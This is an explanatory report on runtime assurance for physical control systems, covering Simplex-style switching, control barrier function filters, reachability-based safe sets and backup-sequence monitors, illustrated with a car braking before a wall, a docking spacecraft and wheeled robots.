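# Runtime assurance: verified safety controllers that override a primary controller at the latest safe moment

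## What runtime assurance is and when a state counts as safe

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe when nobody can prove that the program or person steering it will act safely. Engineers put a small, checkable layer between the controller and the machine. While the machine runs, the layer checks every action the controller proposes. It lets an action through if the machine could still be kept safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces or alters the action. Engineers have used the method in aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, walking robots and robot arms. The controller may be a neural network, a planning program or a human pilot.

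Runtime assurance is attractive because capable controllers are hard to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, cites the standard for commercial aviation, which requires designers to show that safety holds under any failure likelier than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far too long for test flights to cover. Mathematical proof is the alternative, but learned controllers are often too complex for it, and any retraining would void the proof. A layer that only enforces safety is much easier to verify. Its proof can ignore every performance goal, gets no harder as the guarded controller grows more complex, and remains valid when that controller changes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on learned control of mobile networks, says the learned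 policy "is never verified at all", only the fallback and the condition for switching to it. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the layer to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### The parts and one control cycle

The primary controller is the capable but unverified one. The backup controller only has to bring the system to safety, and it can be very crude. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a backup that turns a satellite's solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground. A monitor determines whether the primary controller's action may pass, and a switch sends either that action or the backup's to the system.

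A car driving straight at a wall shows how the parts work. The car is d metres from the wall, approaches at v metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Under full braking it stops in v seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2 metres. Suppose the layer runs ten times a second, and a cycle begins with the car 8.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s.

1. The primary controller reads the state and proposes full acceleration.
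2. The monitor computes where that would leave the car a tenth of a second later: 8.095 m from the wall, at 4.1 m/s.
3. From 4.1 m/s the car needs 8.405 m to stop. It would have only 8.095 m, so the monitor rejects the action.
4. The switch sends the backup controller's command, full braking. The cycle ends with the car at 8.105 m and 3.9 m/s, a speed from which it needs about 7.6 m.

Then the next cycle starts and the primary controller gets another chance.

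Any acceleration up to about 0.24 m/s² would still have left the car able to stop, so a layer that adjusts actions could have passed on that value instead of braking hard. Sources differ on whether to call both designs runtime assurance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "runtime assurance" only for layers that switch to a backup, and "safety filter" for those that modify an action as little as possible. This report follows Hobbs and colleagues in counting both as runtime assurance, and uses "safety filter" for any component that turns a proposed action into one that preserves safety.

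### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

The architecture was first developed because people in industry were afraid to update working software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a research department that had improved a production process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had taken the whole process down.

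The standard safeguard of the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because any design error is in every copy. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

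Their Simplex architecture dropped the requirement that the programs agree. Two controllers can give quite different commands as long as both keep the plant within its requirements, and a trusted "safety unit" sits between the new software and everything outside its own module. In a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. They reported that the audience's changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, worked through the control questions and applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

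Sha later stated the principle in general form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the result keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's example is a program that combines a fast, unverified sorter with a slow, verified one. The fast sorter rearranges the list, and the program checks that the result is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the program falls back on the slow sorter, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast sorter does.

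Control is harder than sorting, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. But one can check whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the rule "if a command might lead to instability, we always reject it", and any other command is accepted without proof that it is correct. Its real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The unverifiable component can also be a person, such as a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump with a button.

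Other fields arrived at much the same design under other names. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the layer is called a "shield". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the term to that field in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, taking it from earlier work by Bloem and others on enforcing formal specifications. Roboticists mostly call the layer a "safety filter". In *The Safety Filter*, a review that aims to unify these methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) complain that research on them is fragmented and occasionally reinvents existing ideas. The original architecture, Simplex, is still in use. According to Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, it is emerging as a way to allow machine-learning components in aircraft, and both NASA and the standards body ASTM have published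 guidelines for it.

### When a state counts as safe

The discussion so far has relied on a loose notion of a "safe way out". A few definitions make it exact, and the car example can illustrate all of them.

A *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next. For the car, it is the pair d and v. The *constraint set* contains all states that violate no safety rule at a given instant. The only rule here is not to pass through the wall, so the constraint set is all states with d ≥ 0, at any speed.

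That set is a poor guide to safety. At 4 m/s the car needs 4²/2 = 8 m to stop. At a distance of 7 m it has violated no rule, and yet the crash is already unavoidable: if it brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it still reaches the wall at about 1.4 m/s. In general the car can stop in time if and only if v²/2 ≤ d, which is the same as

v² ≤ 2d.

(A car that stands still or moves away from the wall is fine at any distance.)

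An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, under a given controller. The states with v² ≤ 2d form such a set when the controller brakes fully until the car stops and then keeps it still. For each metre the car travels while braking at 1 m/s², v² and 2d both fall by 2. The difference 2d − v² therefore stays constant until the car stops, so a car that starts in the set stays in it.

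A *safe set* must be invariant and lie entirely within the constraint set, so that a system that starts in it always satisfies the constraints under the controller in use. Invariance alone is not enough, because a crashed vehicle that stays crashed is also in an invariant set.

A state is safe or unsafe only relative to the controller in use, a point Hobbs and colleagues stress. Suppose the backup controller brakes at only half strength, 0.5 m/s², perhaps for passengers' comfort. The stopping distance doubles to v² metres, and the safe set shrinks to v² ≤ d. A car 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s would stop in time with the full-strength backup but hit the wall with this one.

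The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any permitted control could achieve. For the car, it is the set v² ≤ 2d, because no permitted action stops the car sooner than full braking. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for the same model, with the signs arranged differently.

| Distance and speed | Violates a rule now? | Safe with full braking? | Safe with half braking? |
|---|---|---|---|
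| 20 m, 4 m/s | no | yes (needs 8 m) | yes (needs 16 m) |
| 10 m, 4 m/s | no | yes (needs 8 m) | no (needs 16 m) |
| 7 m, 4 m/s | no | no (needs 8 m) | no (needs 16 m) |
| 2 m, 1 m/s | no | yes (needs 0.5 m) | yes (needs 1 m) |

The last two rows show why distance from the danger is the wrong measure of safety. The car 2 m from the wall can stop before hitting it, while the car at 7 m cannot.

The viability kernel of a real machine can rarely be written as a one-line formula, and computing a large safe set can be very difficult, but finding a small one is usually easy. A *terminal set* is a small invariant set in which a backup plan must end. For the car, it is the set of states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, because a car that has stopped short of the wall will stay there as long as it keeps its brakes on. A plan that reaches such a state in four seconds is therefore enough to guarantee safety for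 all later time. On a real road, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, so "parked off the road" is a better choice. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so their designers use circular holding patterns. Spacecraft can use a safe orbit.

Papers differ in what they mean by "safe set". Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, use it for what this report calls the constraint set, while Hsu and colleagues warn in a separate box that the two are different.

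### Why checking only the next state is too late

A monitor that looks only one step ahead and rejects any action that breaks a rule can fail to keep a system safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is bad it may be too late to act.

Suppose the car approaches the wall at a steady 4 m/s from 7 m away, and every tenth of a second a monitor tests only whether the car's next position is still short of the wall. The car covers 0.4 m per cycle, so the monitor approves seventeen cycles in a row, each correctly by its own test. At the eighteenth, it rejects the action and the backup controller brakes, but the car is 0.2 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop. It hits the wall at 3.95 m/s, only about one per cent slower than its original speed.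 Alshiekh and colleagues describe the same problem with a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

Looking a single step ahead is enough, though, if the monitor tests whether the next state lies in the *safe set*. If it does, the monitor can let the action pass, because the backup controller could still rescue the car from there. If it does not, the backup controller takes over at once. The rescue works because the present state is in the safe set, as the monitor checked in the previous cycle. This only requires that the car start in the safe set and that the model be right. The definition of the set already accounts for what happens after the next step, which is why so much of the field's effort goes into computing such sets or finding ways to avoid computing them.

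### The two demands on every design

Hobbs and colleagues give the layer two objectives. It must enforce the safety constraints, and it must keep the action it sends to the machine as close to the proposed one as those constraints allow.

The second demand matters because the first is trivial to meet. A layer that rejects every action will keep the car parked and never let it hit a wall. Similarly, Mehmood and colleagues define a monitor as "correct" if it accepts only sequences of actions that keep the system within the rules forever, and they note that a monitor that accepts nothing meets this definition. They therefore prove a second property, transparency, which means that the primary controller's actions always go through if it never proposes one that would make recovery impossible and the backup controller and monitor are as good as they can be. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot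 that never moves is perfectly safe but may not satisfy some customers. The developers of Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, ranked not interfering above preventing collisions.

How little a safety layer can interfere depends on what its designers know. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, describes a shield as intervening if and only if a violation would surely follow. Sha's rule is to reject any command that *might* lead to trouble. The two rules are equivalent when the model is exact, but they differ when, for example, the road may be icy. If the car's brakes could deliver anything between 0.5 and 1 m/s², a crash is possible but not certain at 4 m/s with 10 m left to stop, and a layer that waits for certainty will sometimes let the car crash. Guaranteeing safety under uncertainty therefore requires the layer to intervene sometimes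 when no crash would have happened.

Other unnecessary interventions come from the design itself. Kim and colleagues compare layers by the set of states in which each leaves the primary controller's action unchanged. The larger that set, the less often the layer intervenes. Suppose the same car approaches the wall at a steady 4 m/s, on a dry road with fully working brakes, and its primary controller would brake in time. A layer whose backup controller brakes at half strength has to take over 16 m from the wall, while one whose backup brakes fully can wait until 8 m. At 4 m/s those points are two seconds apart, and in that interval the first layer overrides a primary controller that would have stopped the car anyway.

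## Computing a safe region in advance and keeping the system inside it

For a machine more complicated than the car, engineers can compute a safe set numerically before deployment. They store the result as a function h of the state, where h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, h = 2d − v². Checking whether a state is in the set while the machine runs then takes one evaluation of h.

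### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A *Lyapunov function* V measures how far a system is from rest and never increases under a given controller. A system that starts in a region V ≤ c therefore stays in it, so every such region is invariant. To get a safe set, the designer picks the largest c for which the region lies within the constraint set, and sets h = c − V.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring. Its position x and velocity w must each stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration is −x − w. Their Lyapunov function is V = 1.2x² + 0.2xw + 1.1w². As the mass moves, V falls at the rate 0.2x² + 2w², which is never negative, so a mass that starts in the region V ≤ 1 stays there. That region fits within the limits, so it is a safe set. It covers about 69% of the permitted states and leaves out some that are also safe. Lyapunov functions often exclude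 safe states because they establish that the system settles down, which is more than safety requires.

A *barrier certificate* proves only that the system cannot cross the edge of the set, which is all that safety requires. Finding either kind of function by hand is hard, but if the system's equations are polynomials, a computer can search for one using *sum-of-squares optimisation*. The designer fixes the degree of a candidate polynomial, and the solver looks for coefficients that make each quantity that must not be negative a sum of squares, which can never be negative. In the spring example, the rate at which V falls is already a sum of two squares, which proves that V never increases.

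This method returns a polynomial and a proof that covers every state, and most alternatives don't provide both. The solving time depends on the size of a matrix that has one row for each possible monomial whose degree is at most half the polynomial's degree. For a polynomial of degree four, the matrix has 6 rows with two state variables, 28 with six and 91 with twelve, and the solving time grows much faster than the number of rows. A failed search doesn't rule out a suitable polynomial, because one of higher degree might work.

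### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability makes no assumption about the form of h and is designed to compute the viability kernel itself. It needs a model of the system, limits on the control and on the disturbance, and a margin that is negative in the states to avoid. For the car, the margin is the distance d. The method computes a *value function*, which gives the smallest margin the system will ever reach from each starting state under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The car's value function is d − v²/2, which is half of h and equals the gap that remains after full braking.

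The states from which failure is unavoidable are called a backward reachable tube. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that all states outside this tube form the largest safe set. The slope of the value function also gives the best control in each state, so the method provides both the safe set and a backup controller.

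The usual way to compute the value function is to lay a grid over the states and work backwards in time from the failures. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, judged grids unsuitable for their six-variable rocket. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, used a grid of 80 × 80 × 60 points, or 384,000, for two vehicles, whose relative position and heading take three variables to describe. Three vehicles have nine variables, and a grid of the same resolution would need more than 50 quadrillion points.

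### Learning the function with a neural network

Both groups used DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021. It replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states. The computation required then depends on how complicated the solution is, not directly on the number of variables. Borquez and colleagues trained their network for the rocket in about two hours, and Kim, Sharpless and colleagues trained theirs for the three vehicles in about seven.

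Kim, Sharpless and colleagues compared their network with an established type of neural barrier function, which learns from regions that the designer marks as safe or unsafe. They simulated the vehicles from many starting positions, using each network as the safety filter. With the established network, 28–31% of the starts were labelled safe but ended in a collision, compared with 0.8–2.2% with the new network.

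They then corrected for the remaining error by simulating three million starts, comparing each predicted margin with the actual one, and subtracting an allowance large enough to reach a chosen confidence of between 98.5% and 99.5%. With this correction, none of the starts labelled safe led to a collision in the comparison, but the network rejected 7–16% of the starts even though they were safe.

The resulting guarantee is statistical. It bounds the share of wrongly approved states among states drawn like those in the sample, but does not guarantee that any particular state is safe. Even three million correct predictions in a row would show only that fewer than about one in a million is wrong. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues also assume a correct model and perfect knowledge of the vehicles' positions, and warn that safety may fail in situations the sample did not cover well. The guarantee for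 the rocket's network is also statistical, since Borquez and colleagues checked it by a related sampling method.

A full proof would also have to cover the states between the samples. One way is to divide the state space into small boxes and calculate bounds on the network's output and slope over each box, but the number of boxes can grow as fast as the number of grid points did. The slope matters because a filter uses it to work out which actions are safe. An exact value function can have kinks where it has no slope, and Choi, Lee and colleagues warn that a set may stop being invariant at such points. They prove that a smooth function need only satisfy an inequality version of their equation to be a valid barrier function. The inequality is easier for a network to satisfy, but someone still has to check that the trained network satisfies it everywhere.

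### Switching at the edge of the set

The simplest way to use a stored set is the switching cycle described earlier, with h evaluated at the predicted next state. The check takes little computation and is easy to verify, but the resulting motion can be jerky.

Suppose again that the car starts 8.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and that its primary controller proposes full acceleration in every cycle. The layer brakes fully for sixteen cycles, until the car has slowed to 2.4 m/s. At that speed, the car could accelerate fully for a tenth of a second and still have room to stop, so the monitor allows the proposed acceleration. One cycle later, accelerating again would not leave enough room, so the car brakes fully until it stops a centimetre from the wall. Engineers call this rapid alternation *chattering*.

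A *latched* design avoids chattering by leaving the backup controller in charge until a release condition holds, such as the car having stopped. Designers also often switch at the edge of a slightly smaller set, so that a small error does not carry the system out of the full safe set. Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup controller should then steer the system from the buffer between the two sets back into the smaller one.

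### The barrier condition and the smallest correction

The alternative is to adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it. It rests on a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes. If h and the controller are reasonably smooth, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of its edge, where h = 0. For the car, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration u, so

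ḣ = −2v(1 + u).

While the car is moving towards the wall, this is non-negative only if u ≤ −1, so full braking is the only safe action on the edge of the safe set.

A filter cannot rely on Nagumo's condition alone, because the edge is infinitely thin and a controller that acts at intervals would step across it. The *barrier condition* therefore applies throughout the set:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. Closer to the edge the permitted rate shrinks, and on the edge itself the condition becomes Nagumo's. Since h can never fall faster than an exponential decay, a system that starts inside the set never gets out. Some designs replace αh with another increasing function of h that is zero at the edge. If some permitted action satisfies the condition in every state of the set, h is a *control barrier function*.

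In each cycle, the filter then solves the following problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² over the permitted actions u, subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

Here x is the state and u_p is the action that the primary controller proposes. In many vehicles and robots the control enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the constraint linear in u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which standard software can solve within a control cycle. For the approaching car, the constraint works out as

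u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1,

and the filter sends whichever is lower, the proposed acceleration or this limit.

The method works only if the quadratic program has a solution in every state of the safe set, because otherwise the filter has no safe action to send. The car meets this condition. Full braking makes ḣ zero, and αh is never negative inside the set, so full braking is always a solution. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, in general, a suitable increasing function of h exists if some permitted control can keep the system in the set. The designer therefore doesn't need a separate backup controller with the quadratic program, but still has to find the safe set.

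The rate of change of h must also depend on the control. The distance d alone does not qualify, because its rate of change is −v whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant.

### Early, gentle correction or late, abrupt switching

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. When the car is at d = 1 m and v = 1 m/s, h = 1. With α = 1, the limit is u ≤ −0.5, so the filter requires at least half braking. With α = 4, the limit is u ≤ 1, so the filter allows even full acceleration. Both filters are safe because the car needs only half a metre to stop.

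If the car approaches at a steady speed, the filter begins to act 1/α seconds before the last moment when full braking would work. At 4 m/s, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Starts to act at | Time before the last safe moment | Braking reaches 0.6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 12 m | 1 s | after about 1 s |
| Barrier filter, α = 4 | 9 m | 0.25 s | after about 0.25 s |
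| Switch to full braking | 8 m | none | at once |

Acting early makes the correction smooth and leaves some room for error. Borquez and colleagues point out that with a last-minute switch the slightest delay can cause a violation, and in their simulations a delay of one time step made some filters narrowly miss their target. But acting early can also interfere with the primary controller unnecessarily. If the primary controller was about to brake at 9 m anyway, the filter with α = 1 has needlessly slowed the car for three metres.

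Two experiments suggest that an intermediate setting works best. Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket that had to reach its landing pad within one second, and varied a constant that plays the same role as α. The total penalty, which combined thrust and distance from the pad, fell steeply as the constant rose to about 1, then increased slightly because a filter that intervenes later has to make larger corrections.

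Kim, Sharpless and colleagues ran small wheeled robots for five minutes at each setting. With the constant α at 0, which never lets h fall, the robots reached 12.6 targets a minute and collided once. At 0.5 they reached 29.2 targets a minute and collided twice. At 1 they reached only slightly more targets, 30.6 a minute, but collided nine times. With no filter, they reached 20.8 targets a minute and collided 37 times. These counts are small. Also, α is a rate per second, and the right value depends on how fast the machine can react, so a good value for one machine may be a bad one for another.

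The speed of the computer also limits α. In one cycle, h can fall by roughly αh times the cycle length, so a layer that runs ten times a second needs α below about 10 to ensure that a single cycle can't use up the whole margin.

### Four filters for a docking spacecraft

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues tested both kinds of intervention on the same task in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). A 12 kg spacecraft with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis had to approach another spacecraft from 9.85 km away. Its speed could not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.004 m/s for every metre between the two spacecraft, or 10 m/s along any axis. The primary controller was deliberately aggressive and ignored these limits.

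Two of the four filters used a formula for the safe set. In every cycle, the other two simulated the next five seconds under a backup controller that steered the spacecraft towards a parking orbit requiring no fuel. In each pair, one filter switched controllers and the other solved a quadratic program. Dunlap and colleagues averaged the computing time over 100 simulations.

| How the filter judges safety | How it intervenes | Relative computing time | Behaviour |
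|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switching | 1.00 | held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Formula | Quadratic program | 3.25 | acted early, never touched the limit |
| Simulation | Switching | 11.31 | chattered |
| Simulation | Quadratic program | 13.33 | looked identical to the quadratic program with a formula |

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. Computing time depended far more on how a filter checked safety than on how it intervened. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula wherever one can be found, switching where computing power is scarce, and quadratic programs for physical tests and operation.

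However, the comparison makes the formula look better than it is. Dunlap and colleagues calculated that the thrusters were strong enough to make every state within the speed limits safe, so the constraint set was already the safe set. They therefore didn't have to compute a smaller set, which is the step where grids and polynomial searches fail on larger systems.

### When no action satisfies the condition

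A quadratic program most often has no solution because the designer chose h without considering what the actuators can do. In the car example, the rate of change of d does not contain u, so a designer might apply the barrier condition twice. With α = 1, the first application requires v ≤ d. The designer then treats d − v as a new barrier function, and the second application gives u ≤ d − 2v. This construction, called a *high-order control barrier function*, is valid if the brakes have unlimited strength.

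The new limit fails with real brakes, which can slow the car by at most 1 m/s². At a steady 4 m/s, the limit takes effect only when the car is 8 m from the wall, the last point at which full braking would prevent a collision, and it requires no braking there. By the time the car is 6.6 m from the wall, it is moving at 3.8 m/s and needs 7.2 m to stop. From then on, the limit requires more braking than the car can provide. Even if the car now brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s.

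Other programs fail because they contain too many conditions. Some designs add a second condition that forces progress towards a goal, and *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) shows that the two can conflict even when the control has no limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact feasibility test for linear systems with one quadratic barrier function and unlimited control. A system that fails this test for one positive α fails it for all of them, so changing α does not help. Several barrier functions can each pass on their own and still be impossible to satisfy together, according to the same paper.

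The usual remedy is a *slack variable*, which lets the program violate the condition at a heavy penalty. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses slack when uncrewed boats start too close together or when wind and currents push them towards each other. The program then always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the solution is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

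How much slack a filter uses is therefore informative. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier function from recorded data and accounts for actuator limits during training. Its slack stayed close to zero throughout the experiments. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026), by contrast, compared its method with a barrier filter for keeping a generative model's output within constraints. The filter needed slack at some point in every example and sometimes violated the constraints. The paper takes the need for slack as a sign that h was not a true control barrier function.

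A better remedy is to choose an h that prevents the problem. Borquez and colleagues prove that a Hamilton–Jacobi value function leaves at least one permitted action for any value of the constant, as long as the function is smooth. Another approach derives the constraints from the path the system follows in simulation under a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller ready in any case, for cycles in which the solver finds no solution.

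### Getting stuck, and drifting away

A filter that keeps a system safe can also prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot has to reach a point directly behind a round pillar, and its primary controller always steers straight at the target. When the robot gets to the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar. If the robot is on the line through the target and the pillar's centre, the whole command points into the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops permanently.

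*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that unwanted resting points of this kind always lie on the edge of the safe set, where the correction exactly cancels the motion under the primary controller. For systems with two state variables and a bounded forbidden region, the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one. Some are harmless in practice because even a tiny disturbance moves the system away, but others attract the system from all nearby states. For certain obstacle shapes, attracting points exist whichever stabilising primary controller the designer chooses.

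Tuning is of limited use here because the resting points stay in the same place for any α and any function h that describes the set, as Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method that predicts how long a system will be stuck and adjusts the barrier condition while the system runs. Mestres, Chen and colleagues' result implies that this method can steer the system away from a resting point but cannot remove the point.

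Other remedies change the program itself. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) studies filters with an added goal condition, which can create unwanted resting points inside the safe set as well as on its edge. Its modified program removes all of the interior points and some of those on the edge. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines barrier functions with modulation, a technique that bends the robot's path around obstacles. It also notes that a robot without unwanted resting points may still circle an obstacle forever.

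Another option is to redesign the primary controller. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, show how to choose a linear controller that still brings the system to its target from every starting state once the filter is in place. This gives up part of the appeal of runtime assurance, because the guarantee of progress, unlike the safety guarantee, holds only for a primary controller designed with the filter in mind. It does not cover a human pilot or an existing neural network.

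Filters can also destabilize a system. A barrier function h constrains only one quantity, and the rest of the state may grow without limit while h stays positive. For instance, a filter that keeps a cart away from a wall could topple the pole that the cart is balancing. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, derive conditions under which the whole state stays bounded, and call filters designed without such a check "potentially dangerous".

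Getting stuck can lead to a crash. In the robot experiments of Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, robots that blocked each other eventually drifted out of the region the networks were trained on and collided. The experimenters added a rule outside the filter: when two robots keep nearly the same heading, the primary controller stops pursuing their targets and turns them away from each other.

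## Checking a backup sequence of actions before each step

The methods described so far need a formula, a table or a trained network to represent the safe set. A runtime assurance layer can do without one by checking in every cycle whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the machine safe. It simulates the proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre, and accepts the action if every state on the simulated path lies within the constraint set and the last state lies in a terminal set.

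Suppose the car is 8.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s when the primary controller proposes full acceleration. The layer simulates accelerating for a tenth of a second and then braking fully. The simulated car stops 0.31 m beyond the wall, so the layer rejects the action. If the primary controller had proposed a steady speed instead, the simulated car would have stopped 0.1 m short of the wall, and the layer would have accepted the action. The function h = 2d − v² gives the same two answers, but the simulation method doesn't require deriving h.

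Hobbs and colleagues see two advantages in simulating the backup actions. A simulation of a few seconds is feasible even for machines whose safe set nobody can compute, and it is easier to adapt to new conditions. On a wet road, for example, engineers only have to lower the braking strength in the simulation, whereas they would have to recompute a stored safe set. The main drawback is that the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. It also checks only a finite number of points, so the real path could leave the constraint set between them. Smaller time steps reduce this risk, and testing against a slightly smaller constraint set can remove it.

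### Where a backup plan can end

A car's backup sequence can end at a standstill and a fixed-wing aircraft's in a holding circle, but the terminal sets for a spacecraft are less obvious. Hobbs and colleagues work out two for a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another one in a circular orbit. It can rest directly ahead of or behind the other craft on the same orbit. Or it can coast around the other craft on a closed ellipse twice as long as it is wide, which is safe if half the width is at least the minimum distance. Neither needs thrust, so the spacecraft can't run out of fuel while it waits. But both sets are infinitely thin, so the slightest error in velocity puts the spacecraft outside them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that steers the spacecraft back towards the set, or a larger invariant region around it.

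A larger terminal set also allows a shorter simulation. Suppose the layer has time to simulate only two seconds of braking, and the terminal set is standstill. It must reject every action that leaves the car moving faster than 2 m/s, even with 100 m of empty road ahead, because the simulated car would still be moving when the simulation ends. Simulating four seconds raises the limit to 4 m/s. Alternatively, engineers can prove in advance that a car moving at up to 2 m/s is safe whenever v² ≤ 2d, and use those states as the terminal set. Two seconds of simulated braking are then enough for a car at 4 m/s too. As Kim and colleagues explain, a layer that simulates nothing can only keep the machine inside the terminal set, and a longer backup manoeuvre enlarges the set of states the layer can accept.

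*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) tested this division of labour on a one-tenth-scale car. The car must not pass a "clock tower", 2.54 m from the start, at less than 2 m/s, a rule taken from the film *Back to the Future*. The researchers verified in advance a region containing the states from which the car could stop before the tower and those in which it had already passed the tower fast enough. A human driver could drive the car out of this region only with a sequence of inputs that was certain to bring it back. The researchers delayed the driver's inputs by a quarter of a second to give the monitor a short sequence to check.

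In the reported trial, the driver first sent inputs that would take the car past the tower fast enough, then switched to inputs that might not. The layer replayed the last verified sequence, and the car passed the tower at the required speed. A layer that always braked could have broken the rule, because the car had left the region from which it was sure to stop in time.

### The Black-Box Simplex architecture

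In the original Simplex design, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues does not require this proof, so the backup controller can be a neural network or an optimisation program that is sometimes wrong.

A *permanently safe sequence* is a finite list of actions that keeps every later state within the constraint set if the machine carries them out in order and then repeats the last one forever. If the model includes disturbances, this must hold for all of them. A *recoverable command* is an action after which a permanently safe sequence still exists, whatever disturbance occurs during that step.

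For the car at 8.5 m and 4 m/s, one permanently safe sequence is forty 0.1-second steps of full braking followed by one step of zero acceleration. The sequence ends with zero acceleration because its last action repeats forever, and in this model, commanding −1 m/s² forever would send the car into reverse. Full acceleration is not a recoverable command in this state.

Suppose the monitor has that braking sequence in store. One cycle then has five steps.

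1. The primary controller proposes an action, here full acceleration.
2. The backup controller returns a whole sequence that begins with this action: one step of acceleration, 41 steps of full braking, then zero.
3. The monitor checks the new sequence. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Here the car would end up beyond the wall, so the monitor keeps the old sequence.
4. The monitor sends the first action of the stored sequence, full braking, to the car and removes it from the list. (If only one action is left, it stays on the list.)
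5. The car moves to 8.105 m and 3.9 m/s, and 39 steps of braking remain in store.

Suppose the backup controller has a bug and never produces a usable plan again. The monitor rejects each new sequence and keeps sending the stored actions, so the car stops half a metre from the wall after 39 more cycles. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the monitor accepts only such sequences. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of the machine.

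A controller can also crash or get stuck in an endless loop, so the monitor waits only a limited time and uses the stored sequence if no checked replacement is ready. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the monitor's operating system. The primary controller regains control as soon as a sequence that begins with its action passes the check.

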